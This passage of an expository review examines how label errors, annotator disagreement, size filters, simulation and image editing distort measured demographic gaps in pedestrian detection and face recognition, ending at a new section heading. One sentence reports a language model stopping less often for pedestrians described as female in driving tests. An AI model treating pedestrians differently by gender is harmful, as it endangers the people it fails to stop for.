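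Epidemiologists call errors of this kind non-differential, meaning unrelated to the outcome. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Food Safety Authority, states that they usually shrink an effect. One exception, according to *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, is a scale with more than two categories. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people with light or medium skin and 20% of people with dark skin. If a fifth of the people labelled "medium" are really dark-skinned, the medium group's miss rate rises to 12%, creating a false two-point gap between light and medium skin.

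### Errors that follow the light

The formula assumes that mislabelled people are as easy to detect as the rest of their true group. Lighting can break this assumption because it affects both how a person's skin looks and how easily the detector finds them.

In an invented example, a detector is tested on 1,000 lighter-skinned and 1,000 darker-skinned people, with half of each group in bright light and half in dim light. It misses 10% of people in bright light and 30% in dim light, regardless of skin tone. Annotators mislabel one in five darker-skinned people in bright light as lighter-skinned, and one in five lighter-skinned people in dim light as darker-skinned.

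| | Labelled lighter | Labelled darker |
|---|---|---|
| In bright light | 600 | 400 |
| In dim light | 400 | 600 |
| Missed in bright light (10%) | 60 | 40 |
| Missed in dim light (30%) | 120 | 180 |
| Missed in total | 180 (18%) | 220 (22%) |

In each labelled group, 90% of the labels are right and the true gap is zero, yet the evaluator finds a four-point gap. The same labelling errors can reverse a gap. If the detector missed lighter-skinned people two points more often than darker-skinned people in both kinds of light, the evaluator would still find that it missed darker-skinned people 2.4 points more often.

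Splitting the results by lighting corrects most of the error. In the first case, the gap is zero in both kinds of light. In the second, it is −1.7 points in both, which has the right sign and falls short of −2 only because random errors remain within each kind of light. This correction requires a record of the light on each person, and a "day" or "night" label for the whole image is a poor substitute.

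Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe the same problem in lending, where American regulators have inferred applicants' race from surnames and addresses. In their example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. Group a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An evaluator who assigns each neighbourhood to its majority group measures a gap of 100 points. In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 46.

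They propose counting each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability of belonging to each. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second, which is still too high but much closer. An evaluator of pedestrian detectors could do the same with annotators' votes, counting someone as two-thirds in the darker-skinned group if two of three annotators called them darker-skinned. But votes only roughly approximate these probabilities, and the weighting does not help if the same shadow misleads all three annotators.

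More accurate labels do not guarantee a better estimate of the gap either. Awasthi and Beutel (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found this for software that predicts which group people belong to. In the invented test, labels that were wrong 20% of the time, at random, would have shown the true gap of zero.

### How well do annotators agree on skin tone?

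Most vision researchers have used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists first devised with four types and later extended to six to include darker skin. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten tones. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that used skin-tone labels. Only nine, including Wilson and colleagues', described the labelling process, analysed annotators' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

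Barrett and colleagues then asked 165 people in the United States to rate images on one of the two scales. Agreement did not differ significantly between the scales, but it was higher for images that showed a face than for those that did not. The faceless images were medical photographs of skin conditions, so the missing face may not be the only reason. Even so, agreement may also be lower for street images, where many pedestrians face away from the camera.

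The most encouraging results come from *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers photographed 19 people in varied lighting and collected 25 ratings per image on the Monk scale, five from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one step of Monk's own rating. The average distance from Monk's rating was 0.78 steps in both good and poor light, so the annotators seem to have corrected for lighting.

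Ratings differed systematically between regions, however. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one person at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to rate the same person at 5 to 7. An evaluator who splits the scale in the middle into "lighter" and "darker" could put that person in either group, depending on which raters they hired. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

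Measured agreement between annotators can depend heavily on the statistic used. For a newer dataset, *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated 1,000 people on the Monk scale. They chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.935 out of 1. Alpha is high partly because the sample contained 100 people of each tone, and the lightest and darkest tones are easy to tell apart. In a sample where most people have middle tones, the same annotators would get a lower alpha and put more people in the wrong group when the scale is split in two.

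Their annotators also saw several photographs of the same person when available, while a pedestrian usually appears in only one. Matias and colleagues note that strong light can make someone with the darkest tone look like tone 3. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

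Lighting affects software that calculates skin tone from pixel colours more than it affects people's judgements, and it affects the software most on darker skin. In *True to Tone?* (2026), a study of virtual humans made from photographs, the median error for the darkest class rose from 11 under one kind of lighting to 54 under another, but hardly changed for the two lightest classes. Labelling pedestrians with such software would produce the kind of errors that created the false gap in the invented test.

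Wilson and colleagues had three crowd workers label each person in their training images and accepted a label when two agreed. They labelled the validation images themselves. As a check, they compared the share of darker-skinned people in the two sets, which was 22% and 20.5%. Those percentages describe different people, so they can't show whether the workers and the researchers would have given the same person the same label.

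### Boxes that do not fit

Box conventions matter much more at a 75% overlap threshold than at 50%. When a predicted box lies entirely inside the labelled one, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. The prediction therefore counts as correct at the 50% threshold if the labelled box has up to twice its area, but at 75% the labelled box can be at most a third larger.

Suppose a pedestrian fills 50 by 150 pixels and pulls a suitcase that adds 25 pixels of width. An annotator who includes the suitcase, as BDD100K's annotators often did, draws a box 75 pixels wide. A detector whose box fits the person exactly then gets an IoU of 0.67, which is a match at AP50's threshold of 0.5 but not at AP75's 0.75. If 20% of one group and 10% of the other pull suitcases like this, the detector's recall is 10 percentage points lower for the first group at the stricter threshold and the same for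 both groups at the looser one.

Labels do affect scores in this way. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) redrew the outlines of objects in COCO's validation images and added objects that the original annotators had missed. All 50 detectors they tested scored higher against the new labels, the best of them by 7.7 points. The old and new outlines mostly overlapped closely and differed at the edges, and this kind of error lowers scores mainly at strict overlap thresholds.

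Detectors can also learn the errors in the labels. The original boxes in the Caltech pedestrian dataset were often misplaced because annotators marked only some video frames and software filled in the rest. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reports that only the detector trained on those boxes appeared to locate people well when scored against them. A gap in AP75 can therefore reflect how closely each group's labels resemble the detector's training labels.

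Datasets also differ in how they label people who are partly hidden. Some boxes surround only the visible part of the body, and others extend to where the annotator thinks the feet are. *CityPersons* (2017) reports that a detector trained on full-body boxes, with ambiguous regions marked to be ignored, had a miss rate of 15.1%, against 22.5% for one trained on visible-part boxes. The test labels were full-body boxes, so the second detector was penalized for having learned a different convention. The penalty would mostly affect whichever group is more often hidden.

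An evaluator can test whether box quality differs by group by having a second annotator redraw a sample of boxes without seeing the originals. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes doing this for 50,000 boxes and averaging the IoU between old and new. To compare subgroups, the evaluator can calculate that average for each group within bands of box size, since an error of a few pixels lowers the IoU of a small box more. In *ChildGaze* (2026), a dataset of children's interactions, two annotators' boxes had an average IoU of 0.892 for children's faces and 0.896 for adults', so there is no sign that the children's boxes were worse. However, those were faces, and a small figure on a distant pavement is harder to outline.

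An average can hide a few very bad boxes. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) objects to fixed overlap thresholds because they, too, hide how severe each disagreement is. For AP75, though, the share of redrawn boxes that reach 0.75 overlap is useful alongside the average. If a second annotator reaches 0.75 for 95% of adults and 85% of children, the labels alone could produce a gap of about ten points in AP75.

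### People who never enter the comparison

A detector's failure to find a person does not count as a miss if annotators drew no box around that person. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four well-known datasets and found 60% more objects in KITTI and 5% more in Cityscapes, both sets of street images. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. The KITTI figure includes areas that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". The number of missing boxes in KITTI falls from 22,710 to 961 if we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence.

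A minimum size therefore makes the labels more complete. Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, use the "reasonable" subset, which *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) defines as pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. But a limit in pixels excludes children at shorter distances than adults. With the camera used earlier, an adult 1.7 metres tall stays in the test up to 34 metres away, and a child 1.2 metres tall only up to 24.

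The visibility limit works the same way. A low wall that hides the bottom 50 centimetres covers 29% of that adult and 42% of the child, so only the adult stays in the test.

In this invented example, the detector does worse on children at both distances, and 100 children and 100 adults stand at each.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres away | 5% | 15% | 10 |
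| 30 metres away | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Everyone | 12.5% | 27.5% | 15 |
| Only people at least 50 pixels tall | 12.5% | 15% | 2.5 |

The filter removes all the children at 30 metres, who are only 40 pixels tall, and none of the adults, which eliminates most of the gap. Li and colleagues' gap of 20 points may therefore understate how much more often detectors miss children on real streets, though it could instead overstate this, depending on how quickly detection gets worse with distance for each group.

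Filters can also make a gap appear. Wilson and colleagues' main result, the 11-point AP75 gap, came from 487 people in the validation images. In an appendix, they ran the same eight COCO-trained detectors on BDD100K's training images, which those detectors had never seen and which contain 3,513 people with skin-tone labels. AP75 was 62.0 for lighter-skinned and 62.2 for darker-skinned people, so there was no gap. When they removed occluded people, about three in ten of the total, the scores became 68.6 and 65.1, a gap of 3.5 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that either sampling error or a large difference between the two sets of images could explain why the results differ. Either way, the larger sample gives much weaker evidence of a skin-tone gap than the smaller one, and only when occluded people are left out.

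Crowd workers did not agree on a skin tone for 1,466 (29%) of the 4,979 boxes marked as people in the training images, even though all of them met Wilson and colleagues' minimum of 10,000 pixels. Some of those boxes contained no person, and in others the person was probably in shadow, facing away or covered up. Selecting people by whether their skin tone is visible is selection on a collider, so it can distort the gap in either direction.

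High agreement on the images that remain does not show that the selection did no harm. Li and colleagues' kappa values range from 0.80 to 0.93, but they cover only people who had passed the size and visibility limits. Many of those people have no gender label either:

| Images | People with an age label | People with a gender label | Share without a gender label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 6,483 | 5,936 | 8% |
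| CityPersons | 4,801 | 4,179 | 13% |
| EuroCity-Day | 4,598 | 3,372 | 27% |
| EuroCity-Night | 4,233 | 2,583 | 39% |

Annotators agreed more about gender in EuroCity-Night (kappa 0.870) than in EuroCity-Day (0.800), although gender should be harder to judge in the dark. They may have given up on more of the hard cases at night, leaving mostly easy ones to compare.

The published figures imply that the eight detectors missed, on average, about 4,900 of the 20,115 people with an age label and 3,350 of the 16,070 with a gender label. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, the detectors missed about 1,540 of the 4,045 people without a gender label, or 38%, compared with 21% of the people whose gender the annotators could tell. Among the people with a gender label, the detectors missed women only 1.2 points more often than men. If half of the people without a gender label were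 men, and the detectors missed those men ten points more often than the women without a label, the overall gap would reverse, with men missed about half a point more often.

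## What can simulated and synthetic images settle?

In a simulated street scene, the evaluator chooses each pedestrian's group and position, so nobody has to guess the group from the image. The rendering software supplies an exact bounding box for each pedestrian, even one too faint for an annotator to classify. The evaluator can also make the same-scene comparison directly by rendering a scene with an adult, then rendering it again with a child in the adult's place.

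### One change in a fixed scene

If everything else stays the same, only the replacement can have changed the detector's output. Because the evaluator sets the group, place and time of day no longer influence it, and no back-door path remains in the causal graph. Both groups also appear in every scene, which guarantees overlap.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 scenes twice, with these invented results:

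| | Child found | Child missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult found | 800 | 65 |
| Adult missed | 15 | 120 |

The detector misses 18.5% of the children and 13.5% of the adults, a gap of 5 points that comes entirely from the 80 scenes where the two results differ. The margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, compared with about 3.2 if the children and adults had been tested in separate sets of 1,000 scenes. The claim is only about the swapped figure, so the evaluator can make it without deciding whether race or sex can be a cause.

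### One detector, photographs and a simulator

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on both kinds of image. The photographs came from FACET, which has labels for lighting as well as skin tone. They measured recall, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the detector's average confidence in the people it found.

| People compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone, at ten levels of artificial darkness | Recall was highest for the lightest tone and lowest for the darkest at every level |
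| 1,000 random images per tone | Lighter tones generally still had higher recall, but confidence showed no clear gap |
| People labelled "well lit" | Lighter tones had higher recall and confidence |
| People labelled "dimly lit" | Tones were about equal |
| Only images where everyone has the same tone | Darker tones had higher recall and precision, but lower confidence |

The last row contradicts the first two. Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that the detector treats people differently when several groups share an image. A simpler possibility is that the reversal comes from which photographs the filter removed. It removed those of mixed groups, and recall was generally higher in the remaining images. If it removed more of the hard photographs for darker tones than for lighter ones, the order could reverse without one group's presence affecting detection of another.

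The artificial darkness is also a poor stand-in for night. Pathiraja and colleagues multiplied every pixel value by a factor as low as 0.1, yet recall stayed between about 78% and 85% for all tones, whereas Li and colleagues' detectors missed roughly twice as many people at night as by day. Darkening images this way preserves the relative contrast between a person and the background, and it adds no headlight glare or camera noise.

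Pathiraja and colleagues then used the simulator CARLA to remove the confounding. In each run, a self-driving car collected about 1,000 images of a town populated by a single pedestrian model, at one level of fog. This design also avoids the usual problem with false alarms, because every false alarm in a run can be assigned to that run's group. They used ten pedestrian models. The table gives the largest differences in average recall, in percentage points.

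| Fog | Between genders | Between body sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.71 | 9.45 |
| 25% | 2.73 | 7.85 |
| 50% | 2.42 | 5.14 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 2.27 | 4.95 |

They conclude that gender and skin tone mattered little compared with the disadvantage of having a small body, and that fog narrows the gaps. But recall in the simulator was only a few percent to about 13%, according to the plots in Pathiraja and colleagues' workshop version, compared with about 80% on photographs. Some of the narrowing is arithmetic, because the gaps between such low scores must shrink as fog pushes the scores towards zero. The low scores may come partly from the labels, which seem to include every pedestrian in the camera's line of sight, however distant.

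In the gender column, the paper reports both a largest gap (4.71 points in clear weather) and a smallest (0.02). Two genders have only one gap between their averages, so these figures must compare individual pedestrian models. Depending on which man and which woman an evaluator picked, the gap could have been almost nothing or nearly five points.

The skin tone comparison used only one figure per category, so any difference in results could come from something else about those two figures, and some other difference between them could equally hide a real effect. Another 1,000 images of the same two figures would not help. Pathiraja and colleagues left skin tone out of their table for this reason. They chose figures in similar clothes, but the clothes covered everything except the face and hands. The CARLA result is therefore weak evidence that skin tone doesn't matter, and it can't overturn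 the gap in the photographs, where skin tone may also be correlated with clothing, setting and camera.

CARLA offered only about 50 pedestrian models and no simple way to change one feature of a pedestrian. *RESFL* (2025), a later fairness test in the simulator, assigned a Monk tone to each existing model by eye and retrained its detector on 6,000 clear-weather CARLA frames to reduce the mismatch with real images. Retraining makes the scores less artificial, but they then describe a different detector from the one trained on photographs.

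### Faces that differ in one attribute

Image generators can produce far more varied people than a simulator's catalogue contains. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used one to test software that classifies faces as male or female. The generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers into a face. They had people rate the attributes of 5,000 random faces, then fitted a linear model for each attribute. Each model gave a direction in which to shift the numbers, for example to lengthen the hair or darken the skin.

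At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected this by removing the component of each direction that changed the other attributes. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

Five people judged each attribute of each image, including how fake it looked, for a total of 520,000 ratings. Balakrishnan and colleagues used these ratings as the truth instead of the generator's settings, so a face that raters saw as a man counted as a man even if the generator was set to produce a woman. They discarded images that looked fake or ambiguous, and then images of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000.

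They trained two classifiers and tested them on these faces and on photographs of members of parliament from African and Scandinavian countries. On the photographs, both classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect once a regression had adjusted for the other rated attributes, while gender, hair length, age, make-up and facial hair all mattered. The classifiers tended to mistake short-haired women for men. Hardly any light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, which is probably why these errors looked like an effect of dark skin. Balakrishnan and colleagues would therefore add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data.

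The result on skin tone is less certain than the one on hair. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, and nobody had rated the images for earrings. The earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise these women and so hidden a real disadvantage. The generator also often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why long hair did not raise the error rate for men.

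The same approach does not always remove a racial gap. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated 10,200 faces and varied pose, lighting, expression and age in the same way for each group. Nine raters judged whether each of 48,000 pairs showed the same person. All three face recognition models tested had lower error rates on white faces than on Black and East Asian faces. Synthetic faces don't belong to real people, so the raters' consensus served as the correct answer. That consensus could be biased, because people tend to recognise faces from their own group better. Liang and colleagues could not ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world, but the ratings showed no sign of this bias.

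### Edits that change more than intended

Newer image models can alter a person in a real photograph on request. *BiasEdit* (2026) found that editing preserves more of the original image than generating a new one from a description. But the rest of the scene may still change. For *GeoBiaset* (2026), a test of models that guess where a photograph was taken, an image-editing model put 28 people into each scene, covering seven races and four combinations of gender and attire. The model was told to keep the lighting and background, but the paper warns that the background and the person's position in the picture may vary.

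Unintended changes are a bigger problem when they depend on the group. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three image editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or in a wheelchair. None of the instructions mentioned skin tone. The editors produced 5,040 images, and AI judges found lighter skin in 72–75% of those made from Black and Indian portraits and 44% of those made from white ones. Human raters saw less lightening overall but still found a difference between races. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) also found more unrequested changes in men, especially dark-skinned men.

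An evaluator who uses an image-editing model to add fog to a street photograph could therefore also lighten the darker-skinned pedestrians, and then measure a gap between groups that differ less than their labels suggest. In one such model, describing the person's features in the instruction reduced unrequested changes of apparent race by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for portraits of Black people and by 0.06 for portraits of white people. Evaluators can also restrict the edit to a small area. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), for example, changes only the face. However, a new face may not match the body, and a distant pedestrian's face covers only a few pixels.

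Software may also react to the editing itself. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 54 generated and 210 real faces, then scored the images with four image-quality models. On the generated faces, one model, LAION-Aesthetics, showed a clear preference for darker skin. On the real faces, its scores fell whether the skin was lightened or darkened, with a small remaining preference for lighter skin. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered its scores about as much, so the model was mostly penalising alteration. Another model's small preference for darker faces shrank on the real faces but did not reverse, and the generated faces came from only three scenes.

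Xu's brightness change to the rest of the picture works as a placebo and is easy to copy in a detection test. If darkening a pedestrian's skin lowers the detection rate, the evaluator can darken a patch of jacket of the same size and see whether the rate falls as much. Comparing two edited versions is also safer than comparing an edited image with its original, because editing itself may affect detection. Yoldas and colleagues met a similar problem in their text-based driving tests. The language model Qwen-3 stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender the description left out, so part of that difference may come from mentioning gender at all.

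Body size is harder to edit. When Xu stretched or squeezed people's torsos, the scores varied with the amount of distortion and had almost no relation to body width. An evaluator who wants to replace an adult with a child is better off using a simulator, or generating a new person and having human raters check the result.

### Checking a simulator against the street

Simulated images differ from photographs in many small ways. *SS-SFR* (2024) notes that driving simulators lack real lens effects, and Pathiraja and colleagues found that adding clouds in CARLA darkened the sky but brightened the scene. Few researchers have checked how realistic simulated people are. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, counts 50 studies on the realism of traffic and 12 on the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

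A simulator can get miss rates wrong and still measure the gap between groups correctly. If it overstates the miss rate by ten points for both children and adults, the gap is still right. If the simulated children are cruder than the simulated adults and only the children's miss rate is too high, the simulator creates a spurious gap. An evaluator therefore has to check the simulator's error for each group separately, which requires real images of both groups.

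Some researchers have made such pairs. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, which reproduces real drives frame by frame from the same camera positions, to compare how fixed driving models respond to the real and virtual versions. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) restaged 53 simulated scenes in a real car. For a given feature, the system was right in both settings or wrong in both 89% of the time. That agreement is encouraging but hard to judge without the error rates, because a system that was right 94% of the time in both settings, with unrelated errors, would also reach 89%.

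Synthetic images can also predict which conditions are hard. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 aerial images and found that vehicle detectors did worst in urban and industrial scenes, as they did on real images. Adding a few thousand real images of these scene types to the training data improved AP50 by up to 13%. The study tested scenes and vehicles, so it does not show that generated images of people would reproduce a performance gap between groups.

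A small real test can correct a large simulated one. Suppose an evaluator tests a person detector on 100 scenes staged with real people and on simulations of the same scenes. The detector misses 30% of the people in the real scenes and 24% in the simulated ones. In 1,000 further simulated scenes, it misses 20%. The staged scenes were evidently four points harder than usual, so if the simulated and real rates rise and fall by the same amount, the best estimate of the real miss rate is 26%. The simulator's six-point error cancels out because it affects both simulated rates equally. Correcting each group's miss rate this way gives a corrected gap between groups.

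*Sim2Val* (2025) applies this method, known as control variates, to real driving logs. In one case, where the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.995, 138 paired scenes and 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real scenes. At a correlation of 0.5, the same scenes would reduce the variance by only about a fifth. A yes-or-no result, such as whether a detector finds a person, may well correlate that weakly.

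Staged recordings can also replace the simulator. For *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), a dataset of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, volunteers swapped mobility aids within each filming session in a Montreal car park, so the same people appear with different aids in the same place. But the volunteers were all graduate students who didn't use such aids in daily life, so the dataset doesn't capture any difference in how real users sit or move.

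### What a fixed scene leaves out

Swapping a child for an adult in each position on the street near the school would show no gap, although the detector's miss rate in actual use was 21 points higher for children than for adults. The synthetic faces have the same limit. If dark-skinned women wear their hair short more often, a classifier that fails on short hair will fail on them more often, even though skin tone doesn't cause the errors.

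An evaluator can estimate the raw gap on a real street by combining simulated miss rates with records of where people walk. The simulator gives each group's miss rate by distance, light and obstacle, and street footage such as the recordings from Austin shows what share of each group appears in each condition. The estimated gap is the difference between the groups' average miss rates, weighted by those shares, and it includes conditions too rare for a photographic test set to cover.

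An evaluator could also use a simulator to measure how much of the age gap comes from size. They could render a child, an adult in the same spot, and the same adult far enough back to appear as short as the child, with the same lighting and nothing in front. Comparing the child with the nearer adult gives the whole effect of being a child in that scene, and comparing the child with the farther adult gives the gap that remains when both appear equally tall. The test would need many different child and adult figures to avoid the problem that Pathiraja and colleagues had with skin tone.

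## Do gaps in face recognition survive control for image quality and appearance?

The best-known gap between groups in computer vision is probably the one reported in *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of commercial software that labels a face as male or female. One product got the gender wrong for 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that most news coverage confused this task with face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Later work with synthetic faces traced much of the gender-labelling gap to hair length. Face recognition also has gaps between groups, and researchers have looked for their causes in cameras, lighting and hair.

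### Two errors and one threshold

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to calculate a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and a score at or above it counts as a match. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold, and a false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above it. Raising the threshold causes more false non-matches and fewer false matches.

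Image quality affects false non-matches and false matches differently. A dark or blurred photograph contains less detail, so it scores lower against a good photograph of the same person. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of its tests, poor photography can therefore create a gap in false non-matches. It gives the examples of exposure that doesn't suit a person's skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. False matches occur even between excellent portraits because some people look alike. They are more common in a group whose members tend to score higher against one another, which can happen if the developers trained the software on few faces from that group.

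This division holds only for reasonably good photographs. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that very low resolution and heads turned to the side can also raise the false match rate.

### Skin tone and the camera

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, tested 11 commercial face-imaging systems by photographing 363 volunteers in a controlled environment. A single leading algorithm scored the results, so differences between systems came from how they took the pictures. The researchers also estimated how much light each person's skin reflected and fitted linear models that included reflectance, gender, age, height and eyewear.

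People with darker skin had lower same-person scores, and skin reflectance predicted scores better than self-identified race did. This effect was larger in the less accurate systems and almost negligible in the most accurate one.

Reflectance is a mediator, so holding it constant would remove part of the effect of race. The effect nearly vanished with the best equipment, which is the more useful result because it means an operator can reduce the effect.

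Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the work to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each one, they searched for the set of personal characteristics that best predicted same-person scores. Skin lightness was in 61% of the resulting models and race in 6%, always together with lightness. This shows that lightness predicts scores better than race does, but race could still have a further effect, because this kind of search tends to drop one of two overlapping factors. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold.

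Gender appeared in 46% of the models, with men scoring higher. That share fell by more than half when the reference photograph was taken on the same day. Sirotin and Vemury suggest that the difference is related to changes in appearance over time, possibly including hairstyle or make-up.

Two studies looked at how bright the face is in the image. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) sorted images into five levels of exposure and found that the face contains the most usable detail at middle exposure. The share of images in that middle range differed widely between demographic groups. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, equalising brightness closed up to 58% of the gap between white and Black women. It also raised average same-person scores by up to 5.9% for white women and up to 3.7% for Black women. If white women gained more while the gap narrowed, they probably started with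 lower scores. The experiment covered only pairs of photographs of the same person, so it did not test the effect on false matches.

Results from the US Department of Homeland Security also suggest that equipment contributes to the gaps. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, but the median system missed the department's target for volunteers with darker skin.

### Hair, beards and the gap between women and men

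Many tests have found that women have higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches than men. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that in MORPH, a large collection of mugshots, the face takes up 25% to 45% of most women's images and 45% to 70% of most men's. Women's faces fill less of the image because they are smaller and because hair covers more of the ears and the sides of the face.

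In an early attempt to control for appearance, Vítor Albiero and others (2020) balanced MORPH images for pose, expression, make-up and hair on the forehead, separately and together, but the gap between women and men remained. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) then proposed two causes: women's hairstyles hide more of the face, and women's faces differ less from one another than men's do. The second cause would make false matches between women more common even if everyone had the same haircut.

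Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, argue that hair explains most of that difference too, because men have beards. Their software found facial hair in 90% of Black men's mugshots and 70% of white men's. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so beards protect men from false matches. To balance the test, the researchers did the following:

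1. They dropped every image of a bald person.
2. They dropped every image with facial hair.
3. For each remaining image of a woman, they found the man's image whose hair covered the most similar area, and kept the two only if the areas had an IoU above 0.8.

D-prime measures the gap between women's and men's scores. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The table gives the results for ArcFace, a widely used algorithm.

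| | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people, MORPH | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| Black people, MORPH | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| White people, university photographs | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

The gap in same-person scores, which leads to false non-matches, almost disappeared. The gap in different-person scores, which leads to false matches, shrank to about a quarter of its original size in two of the comparisons and three-quarters in the other. A second algorithm, trained on equal numbers of men and women, had gaps of similar size before the balancing, so unequal training numbers do not seem to be the cause.

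Bhatta and colleagues treat a 75% fall in d-prime as a 75% fall in the false match gap, but the two are different quantities. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, and the threshold allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons between men. Among Black people, balancing lowers d-prime from 0.509 to 0.129, which would cut false matches between women from about 6.6 to about 1.7 in 10,000 comparisons. Among white people in MORPH, the rate would fall only from 2.6 to 2.0, so women would still have twice the false match rate of men.

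The balanced sets are also small, with 684 of the 10,941 MORPH images of white women and 2,127 of the 24,857 images of Black women. To check for chance, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of the same size and reported that the balanced d-primes lay more than one standard deviation from the random average. That is a weak test, since about a third of random draws would do the same. The evidence is very strong for false matches among Black people, where the balanced figure is almost 20 standard deviations below the random average. For same-person scores among white people, it is only 1.6 standard deviations below, and the researchers warn that some same-person results are based on very few pairs.

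The beard-detection software was another weakness. In a check on 100 clean-shaven Black men, it classified only 32 as clean-shaven, partly because shadow or darker skin can resemble stubble. The Black men who stayed in the balanced set may therefore have had lighter skin than those who were excluded, and the women were not matched for skin tone.

### Good portraits from different countries

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports NIST's tests of algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Its main result was that gaps in false matches were much larger than gaps in false non-matches and occurred in many but not all algorithms.

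NIST's current tables, last updated in March 2025, keep several factors constant in measuring false matches. Each comparison uses two high-quality frontal portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Each algorithm has one threshold for everyone, which gives 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. For false non-matches, NIST compares good portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks, so the results include any effect of the airport's cameras and lighting.

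In his 2026 talk, Grother gave figures for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35:

| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The fifteenfold difference between Ghana and Poland can't be due mainly to poor photographs. When the test compared a man from Poland with a man from Ghana, the false match rate was one in a million or lower. The test doesn't control for hair or beards, which could account for some of the difference between countries. Other algorithms have larger or smaller gaps. NIST updated its one-to-one test again in September 2026, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms had changed but the gaps between groups persisted.

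### Two programs, the same photographs

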